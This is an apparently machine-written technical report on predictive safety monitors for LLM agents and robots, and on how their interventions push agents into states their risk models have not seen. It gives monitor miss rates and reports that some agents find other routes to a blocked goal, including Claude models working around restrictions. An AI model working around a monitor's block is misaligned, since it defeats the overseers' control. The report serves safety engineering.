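# When a safety monitor's interventions lead an agent into states its risk model has not seen

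## What a predictive monitor does and where its risk estimates come from

A predictive monitor watches an automated agent, estimates how likely the agent is to cause harm in the steps ahead, and intervenes when the estimate is too high. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car, or a program built on a large language model (LLM) that edits files, sends email and runs commands. Engineers build such monitors because some harms come from a sequence of steps rather than any single one. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they leak data. A predictive monitor can intervene before the email is sent.

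A predictive monitor's risk estimates usually come from records of runs made before the monitor was switched on. Once it is on, its interventions can push the agent into situations that rarely or never appear in those records. The monitor still produces risk estimates there, and they look no different from its estimates for situations the records cover well.

### The agent

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. A **state** is everything about an agent's situation at one step that affects what can happen next. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, and the whole sequence from the start of a task to its end is a run. A **policy** is the rule, learned or written, by which the agent chooses its action in each state. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025),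 which presents a language for writing rules that constrain LLM agents, describes such an agent in these terms. The agent receives an observation, such as the output of a command, infers the state from it, and uses the language model to plan the next action.

The builder of a monitor has to choose which facts about an agent's state matter. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the state of an office or coding agent with three facts: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo what it has done. They sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels, which are safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The current level alone predicts the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raises that to 81.6%, so the current level leaves out some information that matters. They kept the simpler version because one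 that also used the previous level caught exactly as many violations in their test.

### The monitor as a loop

At every step, a monitor observes the agent, estimates the risk of future harm, and intervenes if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In *SafetyDrift*, the agent first proposes an action. A classifier then predicts which state the action would lead to, using fixed rules for 85% of steps and a language model for the rest. The monitor looks up that state's risk in a precomputed table, which takes less than a microsecond, and intervenes if the risk is too high. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same sequence to tool calls. The monitor suspends the call, projects the state it would produce, and then allows or blocks it. *ProbGuard*, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), runs a similar loop for household agents and simulated cars.

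Determining which state a system is in can be the hard part of monitoring it. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous plane landing while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane has only noisy readings of the vehicle's position, so the monitor weights the risk of each possible state by its probability given the readings so far. It assumes the worst case wherever the model leaves the vehicle's choices open. Even with the right risk for every state, a monitor can still be wrong about the current risk if it misidentifies the current state.

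The **threshold** is the level of estimated risk above which the monitor intervenes. A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless work, so data alone cannot settle where to set it. At the threshold Dhodapkar and Pishori chose, their monitor flagged 94.7% of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the 34 that did not. They would set it lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

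Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's commercial coding agent. The classifier gives a yes or no on each action rather than a probability over future steps, but it has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Its cautious first stage blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

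### What the risk number means

**Risk** here means the probability of reaching a harmful state from the present one, either within a fixed number of steps or at any later time. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a predictive monitor as one that takes the history so far and returns the probability that a given pattern, such as a broken rule, appears now or in the next *k* steps. Junges and colleagues give the probability of a crash within *H* steps as an example of a state's risk.

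Whether a monitor estimates risk "within *k* steps" or "ever" can determine whether the estimate is useful. In *SafetyDrift*, the probability of ever reaching a violation is 1.0 from every state, so a threshold on it would stop every run at once. That probability mostly reflects how the model defines states, not how agents behave. Two of the three facts that make up the state can only get worse, and every level leaves some chance of moving up, so an agent with unlimited steps always reaches the top. Real agents finish their task and stop, and their risk within five steps varies from state to state.

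The arithmetic behind a figure of this kind is simple. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level. From the mild level, 13% of steps led straight to a violation, 74% stayed at mild, and 13% went to elevated, where the chance of a violation on the next step was 7%. The risk within two steps is therefore

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24.

Carrying on in the same way gives their figure of 46.3% within five steps.

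The supposedly worse critical level has an estimated risk of only 29.5%, because the average mixes different kinds of tasks. Mild states occur disproportionately in research and communication tasks, where every recorded run ended in a violation, while critical states occur across all kinds of tasks. The five-step risk from a mild state is 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration. A risk estimate is always an average over some set of runs, so it can mislead when the current run is not much like them.

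The risk also depends on what the agent does next. The figures above come from agents that nobody interrupted, so they estimate the risk of leaving the agent alone, not the risk after an intervention.

### Which interventions let the run continue

An **intervention** is what the monitor does when the estimated risk is too high. It usually warns, blocks the action, replaces it with another, halts the run, or calls a person. For robotics, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on the control of physical agents, lists pausing, rolling back and handing over alongside stopping. This report focuses on whether the agent continues afterwards, because only a run that continues can reach states the risk model has not seen.

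A run ends when the monitor halts the agent, but it continues when the monitor only changes what the agent does next. Alamdari and colleagues try three ways of making such a change in an LLM agent: drawing new outputs from the model until one looks safe enough, adding text to the prompt about the rule at risk, and letting a safer model write the next output. A robot's safety filter also lets the run continue. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter as a monitor that replaces the proposed action with one from a fallback policy.

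Current coding agents usually keep working after a monitor blocks an action. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the process if no one is there. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which uses this classifier, since August. The code-editor company Cursor also returns an explanation with each block, and its agent often picks a safer path without interrupting the user.

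A person who is called in may stop the run, redirect it or approve the action. Approval is by far the most common response, so the run often continues exactly as the agent proposed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, while the classifier caught 89%.

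It is debatable whether warnings can lead an agent into new states. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) favours monitors that only warn, on the ground that trying to block every violation would drive the agent to look for other unsafe paths. A warning sent to a human operator does avoid this problem. But a warning placed in the agent's own context is meant to change what the agent does next, so it can lead the agent into new states just as a block can.

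*Agents as Software* (2026) separates wrong turns, such as relying on stale data or skipping a confirmation, from points of no return, such as sending an email or submitting an order. A monitor can steer a run back only from a wrong turn, so it has to act early. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* gives 3.7 steps of warning on average. But an earlier intervention leaves more of the run to come, so the agent has more chances to reach states it would not otherwise have reached.

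### Where the estimates come from

Junges and colleagues assume that the builder already has a model of the environment and its probabilities. Most monitors for LLM agents have to learn one. The **risk model** is the learned model that gives the probability of harm from a given state or action. Its data come mainly from three sources.

The most direct source of data for risk estimates is a set of recorded runs of the agent itself. Another is demonstrations, in which people do the task. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to learning from fixed data, uses the example of driving records, which contain only what human drivers chose to do. The third is simulation, which often overlaps with recording. For example, the 357 runs behind *SafetyDrift* come from an LLM agent working through 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment. The labels in that data are rough. The classifier could detect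 that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it had removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless.

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor instead simulates by sampling several possible continuations from the agent while it is running and counting how many break a rule. This makes the estimate only partly independent of old records, because after the first step the samples contain the agent's outputs but no new input from the environment. The samples will therefore miss a danger that depends on how a database responds.

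Recorded runs are biased. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a dataset reflects the policy that produced it, and that another policy may visit very different states. The builder cannot always collect the missing data. For example, a car company cannot put a possibly unsafe controller on the road just to collect data.

The **support** of a dataset is the set of states and actions that occur in it. *SPAR* (2026), a method for learning from fixed data, starts from the observation that any finite dataset covers only part of the possible states and actions, and covers that part unevenly. Outside that part, the data do not constrain a learned model's predictions. A single visit puts a state in the support, but one visit is not enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 20% risk. For someone building a monitor, an estimate is therefore *supported* only where there is enough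 data to check it. A state that is rare or absent in the risk model's data is an **unfamiliar state**, called "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature.

A single risk figure does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Dhodapkar and Pishori put the chance of going from mild to violated in one step at 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.16. The 0.13 describes randomness, since some agents in the mild state go on to a violation at the next step and most do not, and more records would not change that. The width of the interval reflects **epistemic uncertainty**, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more records.

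Another ten thousand unmonitored runs would considerably narrow the interval around the 0.13 estimate, but they would barely improve the estimate for a state that agents enter only after a monitor has blocked them.

### An example: the database-migration agent

Suppose an agent moves a company's records from an old database to a new one. This example and its numbers are invented, but Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes does include attempted migrations against a production database. The team has 1,000 recorded runs, all from before it had a monitor. In each run the agent took one of three routes. On the usual route, it copies the records to a test system, checks them and then switches over. On the direct route, it changes the live database in place. On the detour, it exports the records to files and loads them with a separate import tool. A run counts as a harm if it loses or corrupts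 records.

| Route | Recorded runs | Runs that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 800 | 8 |
| Direct | 190 | 38 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 |

The monitor estimates the risk of a route when the agent chooses it, and blocks the route if the estimate exceeds 10%. A blocked run continues on the detour.

Whoever builds or judges this monitor has to check whether its interventions change where the agent goes. Here they do by construction, but a real agent might give up after a block or return to a route it uses all the time. The risk model's reliability in the states the agent now reaches has to be checked separately. Its estimates can stay accurate after a large shift if the records cover the new states well, and they can be poor in states that no run ever enters. The builder has to act only if the agent reaches new states and the estimates there are poor, and can then keep the agent away from those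 states, handle them more cautiously, or collect the data that the old records lack.

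## Checking whether interventions send the agent to different states

A builder can check whether a monitor's interventions send an agent to new states by comparing how often the agent is in each state with the monitor off and with it on. These frequencies, for one policy with or without a monitor, form its **visitation distribution**. Changing a single action can change the frequencies of every state that follows.

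### How one changed action alters every later state

Write *d*ₜ(*s*) for the share of unmonitored runs that are in state *s* at step *t*. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) the probability that this action leads to state *s′*. The shares at the next step follow from the shares at this one:

dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ dₜ(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

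Averaging over all steps gives the visitation distribution of whole runs.

Switching on a monitor leaves *P* alone, since a database responds to a given command in the same way whether or not anything is watching. The change is in which actions get through. Take a safety filter with fallback policy φ. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the filter allows the action and 0 if it blocks it, and let *B*(*s*) be the probability that the agent proposes a blocked action in state *s*. The filtered agent then behaves as if it had the policy

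πᴹ(a | s) = A(s, a) · π(a | s) + B(s) · φ(a | s).

Now write *T*(*s′* | *s*) for the overall chance that the unmonitored agent moves from *s* to *s′*, and mark the monitored versions with an M. Subtracting one set of shares from the other gives

dᴹₜ₊₁(s′) − dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ dᴹₜ(s) · [Tᴹ(s′ | s) − T(s′ | s)] + Σₛ [dᴹₜ(s) − dₜ(s)] · T(s′ | s).

The first sum is the effect of interventions at step *t*. The second is the effect of all earlier interventions, which the agent's ordinary behaviour carries forward. Even if the monitor intervenes only once, the second sum usually stays above zero for some states, because the agent is now acting from a different state.

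Until the monitor first intervenes, a monitored run is statistically the same as an unmonitored one. The **total variation distance** between the monitored and unmonitored state distributions at step *t* is therefore at most the share of monitored runs in which the monitor has already intervened. This distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences in frequency, and it equals the share of runs that would have to move to a different state to turn one distribution into the other.

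The ceiling depends on the share of runs with at least one intervention, which can be much higher than the share of steps with one. A monitor that intervenes independently on 1% of steps will have intervened in about 40% of runs after 50 steps. Even if the ceiling is low, all the runs that interventions did send to different states may be in states that the records barely cover.

### The break-even risk in the migration example

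The database-migration agent's three routes can be treated as its states. With the monitor off, 80% of runs take the usual route, 19% the direct route and 1% the detour. With the monitor on, it blocks the direct route, which has an estimated risk of 20%, and those runs continue on the detour. The shares become 80%, 0% and 20%, a total variation distance of 0.19 from the shares with the monitor off. This is the largest shift possible when the monitor intervenes in 19% of runs.

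Let *q* be the detour's true risk. With the monitor on, the overall risk is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × q = 0.8% + 0.2q.

With the monitor off, it is

0.80 × 1% + 0.19 × 20% + 0.01 × q = 4.6% + 0.01q.

The monitor reroutes 190 of every 1,000 runs, replacing a 20% risk with a risk of *q* in each. It therefore reduces harm only if 0.19*q* is less than 3.8%, which means *q* must be below 20%.

If *q* is zero, as the ten recorded runs without harm suggest at face value, the monitor lowers the overall risk from 4.6% to 0.8%. If *q* is 15%, the monitor lowers the risk only from 4.75% to 3.8%, and it sends a fifth of all runs down a route whose true risk exceeds the monitor's threshold. If *q* is 30%, the monitor raises the overall risk from 4.9% to 6.8%. The monitor's display would look the same in all three cases, because it keeps showing the estimate from the ten old runs.

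The calculation assumes that the detour is as risky for runs the monitor sent there as for runs that chose it. That may well be false, because an agent that chose the detour unprompted may have had a database suited to the detour. Only the risk to redirected runs matters for the break-even point, and the old records contain no such runs.

### What each kind of intervention changes

The detour became common because of what happened after the block. The table shows that other responses to the same estimate would have led the agent to different states. It is based on the assumptions that a run the monitor halts before the migration starts does no harm, and that a run sent back to the usual route has that route's ordinary 1% risk.

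| Response when the agent picks the direct route | Usual | Direct | Detour | Stopped | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (monitor off) | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 4.6% + 0.01q |
| Halt the run | 80% | 0% | 1% | 19% | 0.8% + 0.01q |
| Block, and the agent takes the detour | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.8% + 0.2q |
| Block, and the agent takes the usual route | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.99% + 0.01q |

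Halting keeps some runs from reaching later states and sends no additional runs there, so the detour is no more common than before. However, 19% of the migrations are left unfinished. Halting can still lead to unfamiliar states later, because the next run may start from whatever the halted one left behind, such as a half-copied database.

When the monitor replaces an action, the replacement moves the agent directly, and the builder knows the first step of the new path because the fallback policy chose it. If the monitor only blocks the action, the agent chooses that step itself.

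A block or a warning can also change the agent's state without changing anything outside the agent. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a guard that can do this. When the guard blocks a proposed action, the screen stays the same, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of retries. But the agent's context, the text its language model uses to choose the next action, now includes the rejected proposal and the reason, and that context is part of the agent's state.

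A risk model can easily miss that an intervention has sent the agent to a different state. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, a state consists of three facts, and a block changes none of them. The monitor would therefore look up the same risk before and after a block, although an agent that has just met a refusal may behave quite differently. Adding the number of interventions so far as a fourth fact would distinguish the two states. It would also show that the unmonitored records contain no runs in which that number is above zero.

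### A robot arm that avoids collisions and fails its task

The clearest evidence that interventions can take an agent beyond what it has learned comes from robot arms. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and in every test run an obstacle stood on the shortest path to the goal.

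The safety filter in these experiments is geometric. A vision model finds the obstacle in the camera image, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid, with another around the robot's hand. Let *h* be a measure of the gap between the two. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that satisfies

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the gap changes and α is a function that rises with the gap and is zero at contact. The hand may approach the obstacle quickly from far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and may not close the last of the gap. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.

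For each task, the team first trained the models on 200 demonstrations in which a person did the task directly, with obstacles in view but never in the way. Two other training sets replaced 150 of these with more varied demonstrations. The replacements in the "diverse" set had no obstacle, and the demonstrator took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. In the "multimodal" set's replacements, an obstacle blocked the way, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side. The table gives the share of runs that completed the task, and each figure is based on 20 runs.

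| Task and model | Direct demonstrations, no filter | Direct, with filter | Diverse, with filter | Multimodal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run in these four comparisons hit the obstacle without the filter, and none did with it. But the filter also reduced π0.5's successes from 15 in 40 runs to 2 in 40, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same filter on the same tasks, GR00T went from 21 successes in 40 runs to 16 in 40, which could easily be chance, and it did slightly better on the sponge task with the filter than without.

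Some of the fall in success may reflect a harder task, because the unfiltered successes all involved a collision, and going round the obstacle is harder than being allowed to knock into it. The varied demonstrations are better evidence that the arm lacked practice away from the direct path, since success rose to between 65% and 90% with the same filter, obstacle and number of demonstrations. In a further test on the sponge task, success rose as the demonstrations included more ways round the obstacle, again with no increase in the number of demonstrations. Even when the team added only 50 varied demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 50% to 60% of runs, compared with 5% with direct ones.

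Huang and colleagues support the choice of data with a short argument about visitation distributions. Let *p*₀ be the distribution in the direct demonstrations, *p*ₛ the distribution when the filtered robot runs, and *p*ᵥ the distribution in the new demonstrations. If the new ones make up a share β of the training set, the combined distribution is (1 − β)*p*₀ + β*p*ᵥ. By the triangle inequality, its distance *D* from the filtered robot's distribution satisfies

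D(combined, pₛ) ≤ (1 − β) · D(p₀, pₛ) + β · D(pᵥ, pₛ).

If the new demonstrations are closer to *p*ₛ than the old ones, the right-hand side is smaller than *D*(*p*₀, *p*ₛ). Adding any amount of such data therefore brings the training set closer to the states the robot will meet under the filter.

The argument is correct, but its condition is stricter than a builder needs. Suppose the migration team records 190 extra runs that all take the detour. Because 80% of monitored runs take the usual route, the extra runs alone are at a total variation distance of 0.8 from monitored operation. The old records are at 0.19, so the extra runs fail the condition. Adding them to the old records still reduces the distance from 0.19 to 0.16 and, more usefully, gives the team 200 runs on the detour instead of ten. The proof also treats *p*ₛ as fixed, although a retrained robot will move differently and so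 meet different states under the same filter.

Huang and colleagues inferred the shift from success rates rather than counting how often the arm was in each position. Their experiment also gives no direct evidence about a risk model learned from old runs, because the part that failed was the agent's policy. The filter computed its distances from camera measurements, with no learned estimate of future harm, and it prevented every collision however far the arm had strayed. The policy's failure is still a reason to worry about a learned risk model, which would have learned from the same narrow set of states.

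### Braking along the planned path

If leaving the planned path causes the problem, a filter could slow the robot while keeping it on that path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and produce short sequences of movements by gradually refining random noise. The filter turns each sequence into a path for the arm. Many times a second, it computes everywhere a nearby person could reach before the arm can stop. If the arm can continue for a moment and still stop safely on its path, it continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

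This works only if slowing down does not put the policy in an unfamiliar state. Römer and colleagues therefore designed the policy to take in camera images and joint angles but no explicit measurement of speed. At a given point on the arm's path, the policy gets much the same input whether the arm is moving fast or standing still. Whether an intervention leads to a state that is new to the agent can therefore depend on what the builder lets the agent observe.

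In one test, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the braking filter and in 43% with a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from the person. For some randomly chosen runs, the team also plotted the path of the arm's hand against the area that the demonstrations covered. The hand stayed inside this area with braking, but often left it with the barrier function, and the policy then struggled to recover. Plotting sample runs is less thorough than counting states, but unlike a success rate, it shows the drift directly.

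Across all the real tasks, success was about 80% with the braking filter on or off. The unfiltered arm violated its safety limits 56% of the time, and the filtered arm never did. In three simulated tasks, success averaged 70% with the filter off, 69% or 72% with braking, depending on whether gentle contact was allowed, and 4% with the barrier function. The large gap in simulation may be partly due to how this particular barrier filter handled the tasks, and the comparison on the real arm is probably the better guide.

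Huang and colleagues object that braking cannot help when the path stays blocked. An arm that stops for a person's hand can continue once the hand moves away, but an arm that stops for a box will wait forever. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work, so the two groups largely agree about when the filter applies. To get around a stationary obstacle, the robot has to leave its path, which requires training on other paths.

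A similar distinction exists in software. If a monitor blocks the direct migration because there is no recent backup, the agent can make one and then continue as planned. If the company forbids all direct changes to the live database, waiting won't help, and the agent has to find another method or give up.

### Where to expect little drift

Drift should be small, or at least harmless to the risk estimates, when the agent's alternative is already common in the data. In the last row of the table of responses, blocked runs return to the usual route, whose share rises from 80% to 99%. The visitation distribution changes as much as it did with the detour, but the monitor has 800 records of the route the agent now takes. Caution is still needed because agents may have avoided the usual route for a reason, such as a test system that was down.

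The effect of an intervention can also fade. If the monitor blocks an agent from overwriting a file, the agent may save a copy under another name and continue, and within a few steps its situation is practically what it would have been without the block.

Some agents also perform well from whatever state a filter puts them in. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) raced a simulated car with a controller that makes a new plan at every step. Without a filter, the car violated safety limits, for example by leaving the track, in 31 of 120 episodes. Adding a filter eliminated the violations and increased the average lap time only from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds. Cao and Borrelli also warn that a filter that keeps intervening can take a run far from the intended behaviour. Lap times do not show which states the car visited, so this result is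 weak evidence about drift. Still, it suggests that a controller that can plan from any position suffers less from drift than one that imitates demonstrations.

### What language-model agents do after a block or a warning

Few people have measured what language-model agents do after a safety monitor intervenes. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. Its monitor checks each action against written rules, such as a requirement that the customer has confirmed an order change, and refuses any action that breaks one. The agent carries on after a refusal, as it would with many predictive monitors, although this monitor does not predict risk. The team tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with 278 runs per model for each version of the monitor.

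When the monitor reported only that a call had not gone through, the agents often tried again, making 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. In 34 cases, or 5.5%, the agent later met the missing requirement and carried out the original action. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, the agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, and later met the requirement and completed 48 of them, or 9.1%. Overall task success was 72.7% without the monitor, 68.9% with unexplained refusals and 70.9% with explained ones.

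Many of the denied actions should never have gone through, since they involved orders that belonged to someone else or tools the agent was not allowed to use, so the low recovery rates do not mean that the agents handled refusals badly. More than 90% of the denied actions never ran, but these counts do not show what the agent did instead, which is what matters for drift. It may have given up, kept repeating the call or found another way to the same end, and each of those leads to different states.

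OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, are broader but less detailed. A second agent reviews the actions that Codex proposes to take outside its restricted environment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials in OpenAI's internal use. In an illustrative snapshot of seven denials, Codex took a safer path four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The internal-use rate is much higher than the 9.1% in customer service mainly because OpenAI counts any acceptable way forward, while Sankar and colleagues count only cases where the agent carried out the original action once its requirements were met.

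The difference between those two measures is where drift occurs, because an agent that takes a different way forward usually reaches different states. If the migration agent behaved as Codex did in the snapshot, about 109 of its 190 blocked runs would continue, and the detour's share would rise from 1% to about 12% rather than 20%. Seven denials are far too few to rely on, but they show why a builder needs to know how often the agent in question continues after a block.

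The wording of a denial also affects which states the agent reaches next. According to OpenAI's documentation for Auto-review, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and is told not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, interrupt its turn. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude Code "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user, but Anthropic doesn't give a rate. A builder can't assume that every agent will follow such an instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

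The best available evidence on warnings comes from a search tool, which is at most an analogue of a monitor. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to a set of questions from a search index and recorded how often agents admitted that they did not know. On one set of 257 questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B did so 15.2% of the time when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. Adding a low-confidence warning above the same passages raised this only to 20.6%, but it rose to 90.7% when the tool refused to return any passages and explained why. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 went from 15.6% to 17.5% with the warning and to 34.2% with the explained refusal. It reached 69.6% when the refusal also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

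Stronger models reacted differently to the explained refusal. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely admitted ignorance and instead answered from memory, but Sonnet first searched about twice as often as before, while Opus searched no more than usual. Search-R1, which was trained specifically to search, searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs where its answer was wrong, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned. Because the same message led four kinds of agent to behave in four different ways, a builder who has measured drift with one model should measure it again after replacing that model.

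The software around the model also affects what an agent does next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) records what agents do immediately after a tool fails. The failures changed which tool the agents called next but did not noticeably change how many calls they made, so a builder who looked only at the length of runs would have missed the change. In one software framework the agents mostly switched to a different tool, while in two others they were more likely to finish the task without further calls.

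Builders can also choose what a failure leaves in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies why small models repeat a call that has just failed, compares several options, including leaving the failed call in the transcript, adding an instruction not to repeat it, replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong, and preventing the model from producing the same text again. Builders have the same choices when a monitor refuses a call. Each choice puts the agent in a different state, even though the files and databases around it are identical.

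### Comparing state frequencies with the monitor off and on

The builder runs the agent on the same tasks with the monitor off and on, and compares how often it reaches each state. The description of a state should include whatever the risk model uses, plus the number and type of interventions so far. It should also include the last tool or route the agent used, because the effects of the tool failures appeared there.

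When the monitor is "off", it is best to keep it running silently, so that it records where it would have intervened but does nothing. The two groups of runs should be alike up to the first such point, so the useful comparison starts there. In the migration example, the silent monitor flags 190 of 1,000 runs, all of which continue on the direct route. When the monitor acts on its flags, all the flagged runs take the detour. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, among the flagged runs, but 0.19 across all runs. If a monitor intervened once in a thousand runs, the distance across all runs would be close to zero, even though every flagged run would still change route.

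The share of visits to states with few records is a better indicator than the total variation distance of whether the risk estimates are unreliable. If the team counts any route with fewer than 50 recorded runs as thinly covered, that share rises from 1% to 20% when the monitor blocks and the agent takes the detour. When the agent returns to the usual route instead, the total variation distance is again 0.19, but the share stays at 1%. The cut-off of 50 is arbitrary, and a low-risk state needs more records than a high-risk one to check its estimate.

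The states observed in two sets of runs will differ somewhat even if the monitor does nothing. Suppose an agent has 60 equally common states, and the builder observes one state in each of 100 runs, then repeats this with the same agent. The two sets of counts will typically differ by a total variation distance of about 0.4 through chance alone. Sankar and colleagues' experiments show the same problem. Their largest model solved 43 tasks when refusals came without explanations but failed them when refusals were explained, yet in 35 of those failed runs it had never received a refusal. A builder should therefore split the unmonitored runs at random into two groups and measure the difference between them, then check whether the monitored runs differ from the unmonitored ones by clearly more.

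The comparison has to be made separately for each type of intervention, because pooled figures can mislead. A monitor that halts nine runs for every one it redirects will appear to send agents to almost no new states. In a simulation, where doing nothing harms no one, the builder can choose at random whether to halt, block, warn or do nothing each time the monitor raises a flag, which makes the groups comparable. Simulation also makes it easier to collect enough cases. The OpenAI snapshot had seven denials in 10,000 actions, and four of those denials led to a new path, so at that rate it would take about 250,000 actions to observe 100 continuations. Counting the states reached one, five and twenty steps after each intervention shows whether the agent returns to familiar states or moves further from them.

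Warnings and plain blocks need one more comparison, because they can change only the agent's context. The builder pairs moments that have the same outward state, such as the same screen or set of files. One moment comes shortly after an intervention and the other from a run with no intervention, and the builder compares what the agents do next. If agents choose different actions after an intervention, the interventions have changed their state, even though a count of outward states would show no difference.

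## Reading a risk estimate where there is little or no data

If a monitor's interventions send more runs to states with little data, the builder has to know how reliable the risk estimates for those states are. Most reasonable methods give almost the same estimate for a state with hundreds of recorded visits, but when a state has only ten, the choice of method can move the estimate across the monitor's threshold.

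### Four estimates from the same records

In the migration example, ten recorded runs took the detour and none ended in harm. The raw frequency of harm is therefore 0 ÷ 10 = 0%, but ten runs without harm don't rule it out.

**Add-one smoothing**, or Laplace smoothing, avoids the zero by adding one imaginary run for each possible outcome. With two outcomes, harm and no harm, the estimate becomes

(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 8.3%.

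This estimate is the right average for someone who began by considering every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely. On the same assumption, there is still a 31% chance that the detour's true risk is above the monitor's 10% threshold.

A **confidence bound** is the highest risk that the records leave reasonably plausible. If the true risk is *q*, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

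1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 25.9%.

A model that could not distinguish between the routes would give each one the average risk across all 1,000 runs, which is 4.6%, since 46 runs ended in harm.

| Method | Usual (8 harms in 800) | Direct (38 in 190) | Detour (0 in 10) | A route with no runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 1.0% | 20.0% | 0% | undefined |
| Add-one smoothing | 1.1% | 20.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
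| 95% upper bound | 1.8% | 25% | 25.9% | 100% |
| Average of all runs | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The first three methods all put the usual route below the 10% threshold and the direct route above it. The choice between them matters only for the detour, which the monitor would allow on the raw or smoothed estimate but block on the upper bound. The bound is also above the break-even risk of 20%, so the ten runs are too few to rule out that the monitor does more harm than good. The bound would fall below 20% after 14 clean runs, below 10% after 29, and below 1% after 299.

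A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the recorded runs. None of the ten recorded runs reached the detour after a block, so the last column of the table is the one that applies to runs that a block sends there. Importance weights, which adjust old records to a new policy, do not help either, because there are no records of such runs to reweight.

### How neural networks extrapolate

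The table uses a separate count for each route. A neural network instead calculates risk from a numerical description of the state, using one formula fitted to all the records, so it gives a risk estimate for any state.

Many neural networks divide the possible inputs into regions and compute a linear function, *Wx* + *b*, within each one. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so their linear functions extend indefinitely, and the network's confidence can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data (reviewed in Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026, *Exactness at Inference*).

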